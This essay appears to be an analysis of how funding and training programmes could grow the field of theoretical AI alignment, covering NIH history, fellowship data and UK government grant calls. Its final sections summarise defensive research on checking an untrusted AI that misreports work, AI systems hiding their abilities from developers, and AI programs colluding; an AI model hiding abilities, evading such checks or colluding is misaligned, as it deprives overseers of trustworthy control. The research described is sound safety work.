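The annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Growth fell to 3 per cent in 2004 and had stopped by 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the episode as a warning for other sciences. After inflation, the budget grew by 76 per cent from 1998 to 2003, compared with 40 per cent in the decade before, and by 2007 it was 6.6 per cent below its 2004 level.

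Much of the money reached scientists through R01 grants, which pay for one senior scientist's project and the junior researchers who work on it. The figures below cover only new projects, not renewals.

| Year | Proposals | Awards | Success rate | Average award | Submissions per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 | 1.6 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 | 1.7 |
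| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 | 2.1 |

From 1997 to 2003, total spending on new awards roughly doubled, as their number rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent. Most of the increase therefore went into larger grants. Larger grants did not necessarily mean higher pay for scientists, because grants also cover assistants and equipment, and some of the rise in size was inflation.

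The number of people grew slowly too. During the doubling, senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13 per cent, and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) in the biological sciences increased by 18 per cent. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned a doctorate outside the United States. Hiring them let American laboratories expand without waiting for new students to train, but some of this growth only moved researchers from one country to another and did not increase the number worldwide.

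The people attracted by the growth in funding remained after it stopped. Scientists submitted 18 per cent more new proposals in 2006 than in 2003, but the NIH made 20 per cent fewer awards. For scientists who had never held an NIH grant, the success rate fell from 20.5 to 14.7 per cent. In the NIH's own laboratories, the number of lead scientists fell by 9 per cent. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research posts.

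The number of proposals rose while funding shrank because each scientist applied more often. Someone who needs one grant to keep a laboratory open will write a second application if the first looks less likely to succeed. The extra applications take time away from research and create more work for reviewers, who are often the same scientists. Alignment theory is more vulnerable to this problem than biology because very few people can judge its proposals.

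Some of the problems began before the doubling. The NIH funded about 60 per cent of applications in the late 1940s and 1950s, according to a Statecraft interview with someone who had helped explain its grant rules to researchers. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen did not blame the doubling for that trend, but they criticised the NIH for not using the extra money to improve young researchers' prospects.

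Most biomedical scientists believed that the doubling had sped up discovery, but American laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew at a steady rate after 1999. An earlier study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that a grant made only a small difference to how much they published. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, or whether the papers got better. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, found no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research.

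Freeman and Van Reenen argued that the NIH would have got more from the same money by spending it more slowly. Expansion disrupts existing work, and the disruption grows faster than the expansion, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Economists often assume that disruption rises with the square of the change. On that assumption, adding 20 people to a field in one year causes 20² = 400 units of disruption, while adding four a year for five years causes 5 × 4² = 80 units.

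This part of the evidence applies quite well to alignment theory, where the case is if anything stronger. The NIH had thousands of senior scientists, established methods and a working system of review, and it still had trouble growing by 76 per cent in five years. A theory group with three people who can guide others would reach its limit sooner. But slow growth appeals less to donors who think superintelligence may be close, because they may not have five years to spread out the hiring.

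Donors can avoid the NIH's other mistake more easily than Congress could. Congress sets budgets one year at a time, whereas a foundation can promise a salary for five years and set the money aside at the start. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested a similar reserve for universities, to support researchers when funding falls. A reserve can't save a team whose sponsors have given up on its research, though, as happened at MIRI.

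### The price of a new topic

A field that can't wait for students has to persuade trained scientists to change what they work on. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money this takes. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it chooses and invites applications. Myers looked at which scientists applied to these targeted calls, how much money each call offered, and how close its topic was to their earlier work.

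Myers measured closeness with an algorithm that compares the terms in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. Two texts that mention the same obscure virus score higher than two that mention cancer. The data covered about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, a scientist applied to about one call in 1,800. He also accounted for scientists avoiding calls when they expect many competitors.

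Scientists needed about four times as much funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. An early version of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step, and most outsiders would call all three projects in Myers's example the same kind of work. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

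How closely researchers' work matched a funding call also affected who applied much more than the amount of money did, though larger sums did attract more applicants. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Moving from pure mathematics to alignment theory is a much bigger change of subject than moving from one monkey vaccine to another. If each further standard deviation also quadrupled the funding needed, a move of three standard deviations would take 64 times the usual funding. Myers did not measure moves that large, so this only indicates how quickly the price could rise. The calls he studied may also overstate scientists' reluctance to move, because NIH staff often used them for subjects that researchers had neglected.

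Other differences suggest that mathematicians may be easier to move than biologists. A biologist who changes topic may have to replace instruments that cost over $100,000 each, while a mathematician mostly needs time to read. NIH grants pay for research, whereas the multimillion-dollar fellowships that forum users wanted to offer Terence Tao would make the recipient rich. And Tsimerman moved much further than any of these biologists because he thought AI safety was urgent, a motive that Myers's estimates can't separate from other motives.

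For a theory group, the most useful part of this study is the effect of similarity. A group can attract mathematicians by raising pay or by bringing the problem closer to mathematics, as ARC did. If mathematicians behave at all like Myers's biologists, paying a senior researcher to spend a year formulating such problems could attract more people than putting the same money into higher salaries. The risk, as Benson-Tilsen fears, is that the reformulated problems will leave out the part that matters.

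Myers found that the scientists who answered targeted calls tended to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than offset the extra cost of paying for a particular topic. He could check this because biomedical journals publish these scientists' results and other scientists cite them. A donor to alignment theory would instead have to rely on the judgement of a few researchers who often disagree.

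### Mathematicians the field never had

Some able people never become researchers, so recruiting them would not require persuading them to leave a successful career. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked for such people among contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for secondary school students. They followed the careers of thousands who took part between 1981 and 2000 (Marginal Revolution, *The Misallocation of International Math Talent*, 2018). Because all contestants faced the same problems, Agarwal and Gaule could compare people from rich and poor countries who had shown equal ability at the same age.

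The higher contestants scored at the Olympiad, the more likely they were to earn a doctorate in mathematics, to be among the most cited mathematicians and even to win a Fields Medal. But contestants from low-income countries later had 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same scores. The gap may understate the loss, because a teenager from a poor country has probably had less coaching and so may be more talented than a teenager from a rich country with an equal score.

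Some of these people used their gifts elsewhere. Contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate in another subject, but this made up for little of the difference in mathematics doctorates. Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste* quotes Agarwal and Gaule as saying they could not rule out that others did valuable work outside research. Some who chose to become engineers or run companies may also not have wanted to be mathematicians.

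The study is good evidence that mathematical ability is less scarce than the number of working mathematicians suggests. It is weaker evidence about the effect of money, because nobody tested what these contestants would do if offered scholarships. They may have lacked funds, good universities nearby, visas or information, and a donor could fix some of these much more cheaply than others. Supporting a student for five years at $40,000 a year would cost $200,000, so the $5 million that Colbourn wanted to pay one established mathematician for a year would support 25 students.

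Whether Olympiad contestants would make good alignment theorists is less certain. ARC cares more about research ability than about skill at timed puzzles, but Olympiad scores are some evidence of research ability, since Agarwal and Gaule found that they predict success in mathematics research years later. In mathematics, however, a student can join a mature field and get a good problem from an adviser. Alignment theory has no agreed set of problems, and 25 of these students would need more guidance than ARC's five full-time theorists could give.

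## Training programmes for alignment theorists

Donors can also pay to train alignment theorists. Several programmes have trained them since 2021, usually a few at a time. Teaching newcomers the background is fairly cheap, but few experienced researchers can guide them afterwards, and few organisations have posts for them.

### From first contact to a paid post

Most people pass through five stages on their way into alignment theory, though there is no standard route. They come across the subject, learn the mathematics, complete a project with a mentor, work on problems of their own, and find an employer or a long-term grant.

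Whether people come across the subject depends a lot on whom they know. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, noticed that most of his applicants either already belonged to the agent foundations community around LessWrong or seemed to apply for anything vaguely connected with AI. Established academics can miss the field entirely. Fernando Rosas has published more than 125 papers on complex systems, but he told PIBBSS, a programme that brings academics from other sciences into AI safety, that he had no idea how to get started until he went to one of its retreats in 2024. Universities are beginning to offer another way in. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course for 2026–27, and its reading list points to similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard.

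Candidates usually already know most of the mathematics from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The Iliad Intensive, a full-time course that normally lasts four weeks, teaches them how to apply it to alignment. About 20 people helped to write the course for its first class of 16 students in April 2026, and Iliad (2026) then published the materials for anyone to use. The course spends one day on agent foundations, covering reasoning under logical uncertainty, several decision theories and tiling, which Demski studies.

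Newcomers also need to know which ideas experts dispute. For example, the Iliad materials explain that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be led through a circle of trades that leaves it worse off. The course concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. A reader who had written a critique of this argument was surprised that the course did not mention the objection. A student working alone would probably not have noticed the omission.

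Most people who want a mentored project don't get one. MATS, the largest of these programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026:

| Track | Applied | Reached the final stage | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |

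In the final stage, mentors ranked the applicants they might take, and those who received no offer went on a waiting list. The list included 39 of the 75 ranked theory applicants (52 per cent), compared with 27 per cent of the empirical ones, so there may have been more acceptable theorists than places for them. The evidence is weak, because people could apply to several tracks and some of the 36 who received offers may have joined an empirical project. Mentors may also have ranked people they weren't keen on.

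Theorists have several reasons to give up after a mentored project, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. One MATS alumnus called working alone "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to try again. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reported in 2024 that funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants, but preferred proposals on a few existing directions to many speculative new agendas. There are also few jobs. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that employers had little demand for people who start new lines of research.

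### The programmes compared

The costs below are mostly payments to participants and leave out staff, offices and mentors' time. PIBBSS's figure is its own rough estimate of what one more fellow would cost.

| Programme | Participants | Length | Cost per person | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS theory track, summer 2026 | 36 offers | 10 weeks, then an optional extension | no total ($4,800 a month stipend in 2023) | 687 applicants, with mentors making the final choice |
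| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 3 months | no figure | resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | 12, about 3 of them theorists | 3 months | about $30,000 | mostly people with a doctorate or close to one |
| Dovetail, first cohort | 4 | 3 months, then 4 more | $6,000 in pay for the first 3 months | 14 applicants, 4 interviews, 3 accepted; 1 carried over |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 16 | 4 weeks | $5,000 stipend | 40 applicants, judged mainly on mathematics |
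| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | no figure | 3 months | $18,000 allowance | research experience or a good showing in the Intensive |
| Kosoy's mentoring, 2026 | no figure | one summer | no separate figure | people who have proved original theorems |

None of these programmes appears to have published the number of participants still doing theoretical work a year or more later. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 49 per cent of the 72 alumni who replied were working or interning in alignment, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. These high overall rates are weak evidence about theorists, because neither that survey nor MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni separated theorists from the rest, and most MATS offers go to empirical applicants. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people who received offers had applied to the empirical track.

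The theory track is a fairly recent attempt to give theorists their own track within MATS. For autumn 2026, MATS offered projects with Demski on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, with ARC on mechanistic explanations, and with several other mentors. Demski planned to meet each fellow for an hour a week and the whole group for another two hours. ARC promised each fellow at least an hour a week with a mentor and said two or three hours was not uncommon. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of fellows who applied for an extension received one.

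PIBBSS recruits more senior people, from mid-doctorate students to professors, and gives them problems related to what they already know. Some of its recruits have been strong. Demski once gave Martín Soto, a fellow who worked on decision theory, a 20 per cent chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. But many fellows do other kinds of work. Of the 12 people listed in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* for 2024, three had clearly theoretical projects. Magdalena Wache developed a mathematical account of causes at different levels of detail, Mateusz Bagiński studied the concepts behind goal-directed thought, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, extended a statistical theory of learning. The others included a journalist, someone studying consciousness in language models and several people running experiments. PIBBSS noted that its fellows were working more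 with current AI systems than they had the year before.

Dovetail trains people only in theoretical research. Altair, who runs it, had a $60,000 grant and paid his four fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 they had done about 1,000 hours of work for $24,000, or about six weeks of full-time work each. They wrote explanations of other people's research and two posts with small results of their own, but no papers. Teaching them the background alone took about three months, as it had in one of Altair's earlier projects, so he extended the fellowship by four months.

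Altair was "blown away" by the quality of his applicants and wished he had more money for them, which suggests that Dovetail was funding-limited. But he admitted that he couldn't keep up with four people's separate projects and had produced no result of his own in three years of research. With more money he could have hired more people, but each would have had less of his attention. He thought he could have eased this by giving several fellows the same project.

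A grant from ARIA then paid for another round. Dovetail (2025) planned to take four to six people for ten weeks at £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 each, and to keep some of them for a full year. One project it suggested started from a theorem that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. Dovetail says that Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow in a later cohort, has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe their whole environment. So fellows in a small programme can produce new mathematics if they have a precise problem and more than three months.

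Kosoy has mentored people through both MATS and PIBBSS, and gives them similarly defined tasks. They choose from a list of projects, and most take an existing idea in the learning-theoretic agenda and explain it more rigorously, sometimes proving basic results about it. Kosoy believes many parts of the agenda are ready for more researchers to work on in parallel. Exceptional fellows in 2026 might be offered a further paid fellowship, but this depended partly on funding, so a donor could help after the training as well as during it.

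Iliad is growing fastest. It accepted 40 per cent of applicants to its April course and hoped to teach up to 30 people at a time. Students who do well can move on to the Fellowship, which offers three months of research with a mentor and $6,000 a month for travel and housing (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026). Iliad then added three more rounds, starting in October, November and December, because it had so many good applicants (Iliad, 2026). It is too early to know how many of its students will become theorists. The course can expand quite easily, since other teachers can use the same materials, but each new fellow needs a mentor.

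### Refine's attempt to produce new agendas

Most of these programmes have newcomers work on part of someone else's research agenda. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran Refine, a three-month paid programme meant to produce independent researchers with agendas of their own. Their ideas were supposed to be radically different from existing ones, as Christiano's and Kosoy's had been. Adam Shimi ran the programme and accepted five people.

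A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi judged it by that aim in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* and scored it zero out of five. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

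The five participants still learned a lot. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though other researchers were less impressed, and some participants had already been working in alignment. The group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

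Shimi blamed himself for not designing the programme closely enough around its aim. He had advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start on alignment immediately, could cope with the strain and uncertain income of independent research, generated ideas, and learned from their mistakes. Each of the five participants fell short on at least one of these traits. He had spent most of the programme on his own ideas about alignment and on feedback, but later thought participants should have begun with a broad survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it.

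Five people are too few to show that such training can't work. If each had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each had a one-in-two chance, all five would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. Refine is therefore good evidence that three months is not usually enough, but it is consistent with a modest success rate. Kidd thought that people who start new lines of research ideally need 12 to 24 months of development.

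Shimi did not plan a second round of Refine. Doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the programme's aim, because he felt that training more people to look for a solution to alignment left the work of finding one to the next generation. He believed he had a way to tackle the problem himself. Few people can run a programme like Refine, and those who can often have research they would rather do.

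### What a new theorist costs

PIBBSS's figures give a rough idea of the cost of training a theorist. A three-month fellowship costs about $30,000. Its affiliates stay longer and develop their own research, and each costs about $50,000 for six months. A fellowship followed by a year as an affiliate would take 15 months, which is within the period Kidd considered ideal.

Suppose a donor pays for ten theory fellows and half of them go on to spend a year as affiliates. The ten fellowships cost $300,000 and the five affiliate years cost $500,000. If all five then remain in theory, the donor has spent $160,000 per theorist.

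The assumption that half continue is a guess, but MATS's 2024 survey gives a range for alignment work in general. Seventy-two people answered, 46 per cent of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni. Of the 72, 56 were still working in alignment. The share of all alumni who stayed is 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 78 per cent if they stayed at the same rate as those who replied. Theorists may be less likely to stay, because there are fewer jobs for them.

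Some of the five would have become theorists anyway, and a donor should not count them.

| Would have become theorists anyway | Theorists added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5 | $160,000 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 | $200,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | $267,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | $400,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | $800,000 |

MATS asked its alumni about their publications, and 78 per cent said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If the same holds for careers, about one in five of the theorists a programme trains would have entered the field anyway. That share is probably too low, because "possibly" is a weak answer, people tend to be generous about a programme that paid them, and programmes tend to choose applicants who are already committed to the field. If the share is instead two in five, each added theorist costs about $267,000. This figure leaves out the benefit of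 getting people started sooner.

At that price, the $5 million for one of Colbourn's fellowships would pay for about 19 new theorists, not counting their later salaries or their mentors' time. If each trainee meets a mentor for two hours a week, the group of ten takes 780 hours of mentoring, or 260 for each theorist added. Nineteen theorists would need almost 5,000 hours, about three years of a senior researcher's full working time.

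### The shortage of supervisors

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders from across AI safety. It concluded that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but organisations had too few senior people to develop them. Even where there was money, each senior researcher could guide only a few juniors well.

Organisations therefore hired people who could work with almost no guidance. They relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, because they couldn't risk a mistake. Some said that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether someone could work independently or had only done well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, to assess four or five times as many people.

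MATS collected opinions about the shortage rather than measuring it. Its interviewees worked mostly on technical safety of every kind, with some in policy, so their answers don't show how much worse the shortage is in theoretical research. Internal limits on staff numbers also stopped some large organisations from hiring even when they had the capacity. But MATS trains juniors, so it had little reason to exaggerate how many juniors there already were.

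When organisations hire only people who need no guidance, juniors cannot gain the experience they need to guide others. How quickly the field can fix this depends on how many trainees become supervisors. Suppose a field has ten senior researchers who each guide three people over three years, and two of the ten leave or stop supervising in that time.

| Trainees who become supervisors | Seniors after 3 years | Seniors after 6 years |
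|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 6 |
| 1 in 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 in 5 | 20 | 40 |

Counting graduates can be misleading. A hypothetical programme could train 30 people every three years and still leave the field with fewer supervisors than before, if its graduates take other jobs or never learn to work independently. In that case, paying a few promising theorists for two more years might help the field more than adding another introductory course.

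PIBBSS shortens the wait by recruiting people who already know how to supervise research. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded the alignment organisation Simplex after working with PIBBSS and was soon due to take on MATS fellows. Liokumovich planned to direct his graduate students towards alignment. Such people still have to learn which alignment problems matter. The approach also depends on persuading academics to change topic, which was expensive in biology.

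Supervisors may also be able to make more time for students. Eight of the nine mentors who answered PIBBSS's question in 2024 said they were fairly or somewhat likely to mentor again, and most considered mentoring more useful than their normal work. A funder could ask such mentors what would let them take another student. They might need a research manager or an assistant, which the funder could pay for, or they might have no more hours to give. Some organisations don't want their senior staff to spend time this way. Resolution, for example, has chosen not to train juniors at all.

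### Can research taste be taught?

Training programmes matter much less if the essential skill can't be taught. MIRI's leaders mostly looked for people who already had original ideas, and Yudkowsky doubted that even brilliant mathematicians would recognise the real difficulties in alignment. On this view, a programme can only find people who already have the skill and teach them the background.

Refine offers some support for this, since its participants came to understand the problem well but produced no radically new agenda. MATS's interviewees also described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. But Refine is a poor test of whether a mentor can pass on taste, because it mostly left participants to find their own direction and, unlike MATS, did not match each of them with an established researcher.

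The evidence that mentors can pass on what they know is mostly testimony. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72 per cent of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, though 82 per cent said this of the other fellows. One alumnus wrote that the greatest benefit was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. Alumni got less from mentors who were inexperienced or short of time, as one would expect if mentors have something to pass on. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CVs, and 21 that a mentor's reference had helped. So some of the benefit came from helping employers recognise people who were already good.

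Tsimerman's training under Sarnak is a better precedent, but Sarnak already knew which problems were worth attempting even if the student failed. Mentors in alignment theory are less sure of this and disagree with one another, so a student may learn a mentor's taste without anyone knowing whether it is good.

Quicker feedback from experiments might help train theorists. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because their authors could not test them, and wanted theorists to work more closely with experiments. Adam Scholl, commenting on Kidd's post, objected that scientists such as Darwin, Carnot and Shannon did not seem to have depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the engineering around them. If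 Ammann and Teixeira are right, theorists could learn from experiments some of the research taste that mentors have no time to teach. But Kidd worried that PIBBSS would drift into mainstream work on current models and lose the unusual research he was paying it to support.

Programmes are also not very good at spotting future researchers in advance, which weakens the case for just selecting people who already have taste. Across several rounds of applications, MATS (2026) found that application information explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A programming test helped to predict who got in, but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the applicants MATS accepted, which makes any predictor look weaker, and their ratings are rough. The unexplained variation could be due to talent that the application missed, learning during the programme,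 or luck.

MATS could check whether its training develops theorists as well as finding them. It already uses a test of research taste in selection, and could repeat the test a year later with both the 36 theory applicants who received offers in summer 2026 and the 39 on the waiting list. The two groups were probably quite similar at the start. If the fellows' scores rose by more than those of the waiting-list group, or if many more of the fellows were still doing theory, that would be the best evidence so far that training develops theorists.

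## Open calls: how many fundable proposals appear when money is offered

Open calls for proposals are aimed at people who could start theoretical alignment research now, while training programmes are aimed at people who might become alignment theorists. If able people are already waiting for money, they should apply when a funder offers it, so the large calls of 2025 were a fairly direct test of whether the field is talent-limited.

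### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The project's backers included government research agencies, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers in any discipline could apply for up to £1 million, and could also receive computing credits and advice from AISI's alignment team.

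UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and AISI announced 60 awards in February 2026. Fewer than 8 per cent of all applications were funded, compared with 59 per cent of those shortlisted.

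While AISI was choosing projects, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new backers brought the fund to £27 million. *Alex Holness-Tofts*, MATS's profile of the man who led the project's strategy and operations, puts it at £30 million. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), and the terms of its grant are the best evidence that money was short. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company would have no influence on the selection and that its grant would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the round could support. Proposals that had passed expert review were therefore waiting for money. At the average award, OpenAI's grant covered about 12 projects and all the late money covered about 27. Without the late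 money, AISI might have funded 33 projects instead of 60, or it might have cut budgets or found other donors.

Another 41 shortlisted proposals received no funding. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. AISI did not say in its announcement whether it ran out of money or its reviewers thought these proposals were too weak. Donors would have had a reason to give more only if AISI lacked money.

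### Reading the success rate

The 800 applications are a measure of interest. An application may take a few days and can win several years' pay, so many people will apply even if their chances are poor. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications for 20 awards of up to £200,000 in an earlier programme to make society more resilient to AI. The success rate was under 7 per cent, almost the same as for alignment, although the two programmes needed different skills. A low success rate seems normal for a generous open call and is weak evidence of how many suitable researchers a field has.

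The number of awards depends on the funder's budget and standard. At the same average grant size, AISI could have made 11 awards with £5 million or 222 with £100 million, and the 222nd project might have been poor. To estimate the supply of good proposals, a donor would need to know how quickly quality falls from the best application to the hundredth. Reviewers' scores would help, as would comparing the weakest funded projects with the strongest rejected ones after about three years, similar to what economists did for NIH grants.

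### How much went to theory?

UK AISI described the 60 projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but did not report in its announcement how many were theoretical. The call was open to theorists. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists subjects roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Two of the call's outside advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, told AISI that they valued its interest in provable guarantees.

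The awards that recipients have described cover a wide range. *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) announced that three senior researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen won two years' funding for five full-time staff to study experimentally whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system designed to have as few goals of its own as possible. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are combining theory with experiment to test a way of training networks whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

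At least three groups have since published theory with Alignment Project money, which would be 5 per cent of the awards. The share is probably higher, because theory can take years to publish. If it were a quarter, theorists would have received about £6.75 million ($9 million), enough to pay ARC's five full-time theorists for more than four years at the top of its advertised salary range.

AISI also has not said how many recipients were new to alignment. Many applicants must have been new to the field, since far fewer than 466 institutions had an alignment group. The recipients include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists known for their work on incentives and information, and Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

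None of these three had to learn a new subject from scratch. AISI had written its research priorities as separate questions for each discipline and suggested that readers go straight to their own. This was probably a good use of AISI's time, since the biologists in Myers's study responded more to a familiar topic than to money. Professors also bring supervision capacity, as do the academics PIBBSS recruits.

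### What the new theorists published

Kalai's project is about how a person can check an AI system's work when the work is too long to read. Many theorists have studied debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Debate relies on one of the two being truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a person could check a single untrusted system instead. AISI's alignment team had argued that any useful method must work even when some steps are black boxes, such as a person's judgement.

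No efficient method can do this for every task. If the final answer depends on every one of a million judgements being right, somebody has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore considered robust tasks, in which the answer stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the judgements are wrong. To defend a false answer, an AI system must then misreport more than that fraction. Someone who checks *k* judgements at random will miss every error with a probability of less than

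(1 − *ε*)^*k*

If *ε* is 1 per cent, 300 checks will expose a false answer about 95 per cent of the time, whether the answer rests on 10,000 judgements or 10 million. It is harder to stop the system from changing its account of the work once the checker's selection is revealed to it.

Three months later, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presented a more efficient solution. The checker saves a copy of the AI system's state, asks a question, restores the saved copy and asks another. The restored system has no record of the earlier question, so it can't tailor its next answer to it. In a trial that used a simple image classifier in place of a human judge, the checker needed about 76 judgements for tasks involving up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

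In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, other theorists (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) soon compared the MIT group's condition with the one in their own improved form of debate. They also proved that no debate method that treats human judgement as a black box can do better than theirs on the same problems, so going further will require an assumption about how people judge.

These results are clear and came quickly from someone whose field is cryptography, but they are still a long way from a complete solution. The method requires researchers to write the task as a fixed series of steps, some of which people can judge, and many important tasks don't have that form. It also checks only particular answers, so it would not catch harm that a highly capable system could cause through actions nobody had asked it to justify.

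Bergemann and Morris's project has similar limits. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI systems that can hide their abilities but cannot fake abilities they lack. In its simple model, a developer tests a system and then decides what to let it do. If more capable systems have aims closer to the developer's, the developer can do as well as if it knew each system's abilities and aims. If more capable systems have worse aims, testing is useless, and the best policy is to give every system the same permissions. A developer would need to know which case applies, and the model provides no way to find out.

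One group's research is close to agent foundations. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, a subject that MIRI researchers helped to develop. They solved the open problem of what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect, and they checked the proof in Lean. In their experiments, programs with more information about one another cooperated more, which is a problem if developers want AI systems to police each other.

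All four papers appeared within nine months of the awards. Some of the research may have started earlier, and well-known professors can often find money elsewhere, so the awards may have had less effect than the list of papers suggests. They probably most affected the choice of subject, since a cryptographer with other grants would have kept publishing, but perhaps not about AI.

### ARIA's mathematics for safe AI

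ARIA, also a British government funder, began with a theory of what a solution would look like. Its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which argued that tests can't certify a powerful AI system because it may find and exploit situations that nobody thought to test. Dalrymple wanted researchers to build mathematical models of the parts of the world that matter to people and prove that a system would behave safely within those models. He considered this approach neglected because fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

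AISI asked many disciplines what they could offer, whereas ARIA looked for people to develop one approach, Dalrymple's. If he is right, ARIA's projects are more likely to fit together. But good theorists who disagree with him have less reason to apply, so the response to ARIA's calls is a less reliable measure than the response to AISI's of how many theorists are available.

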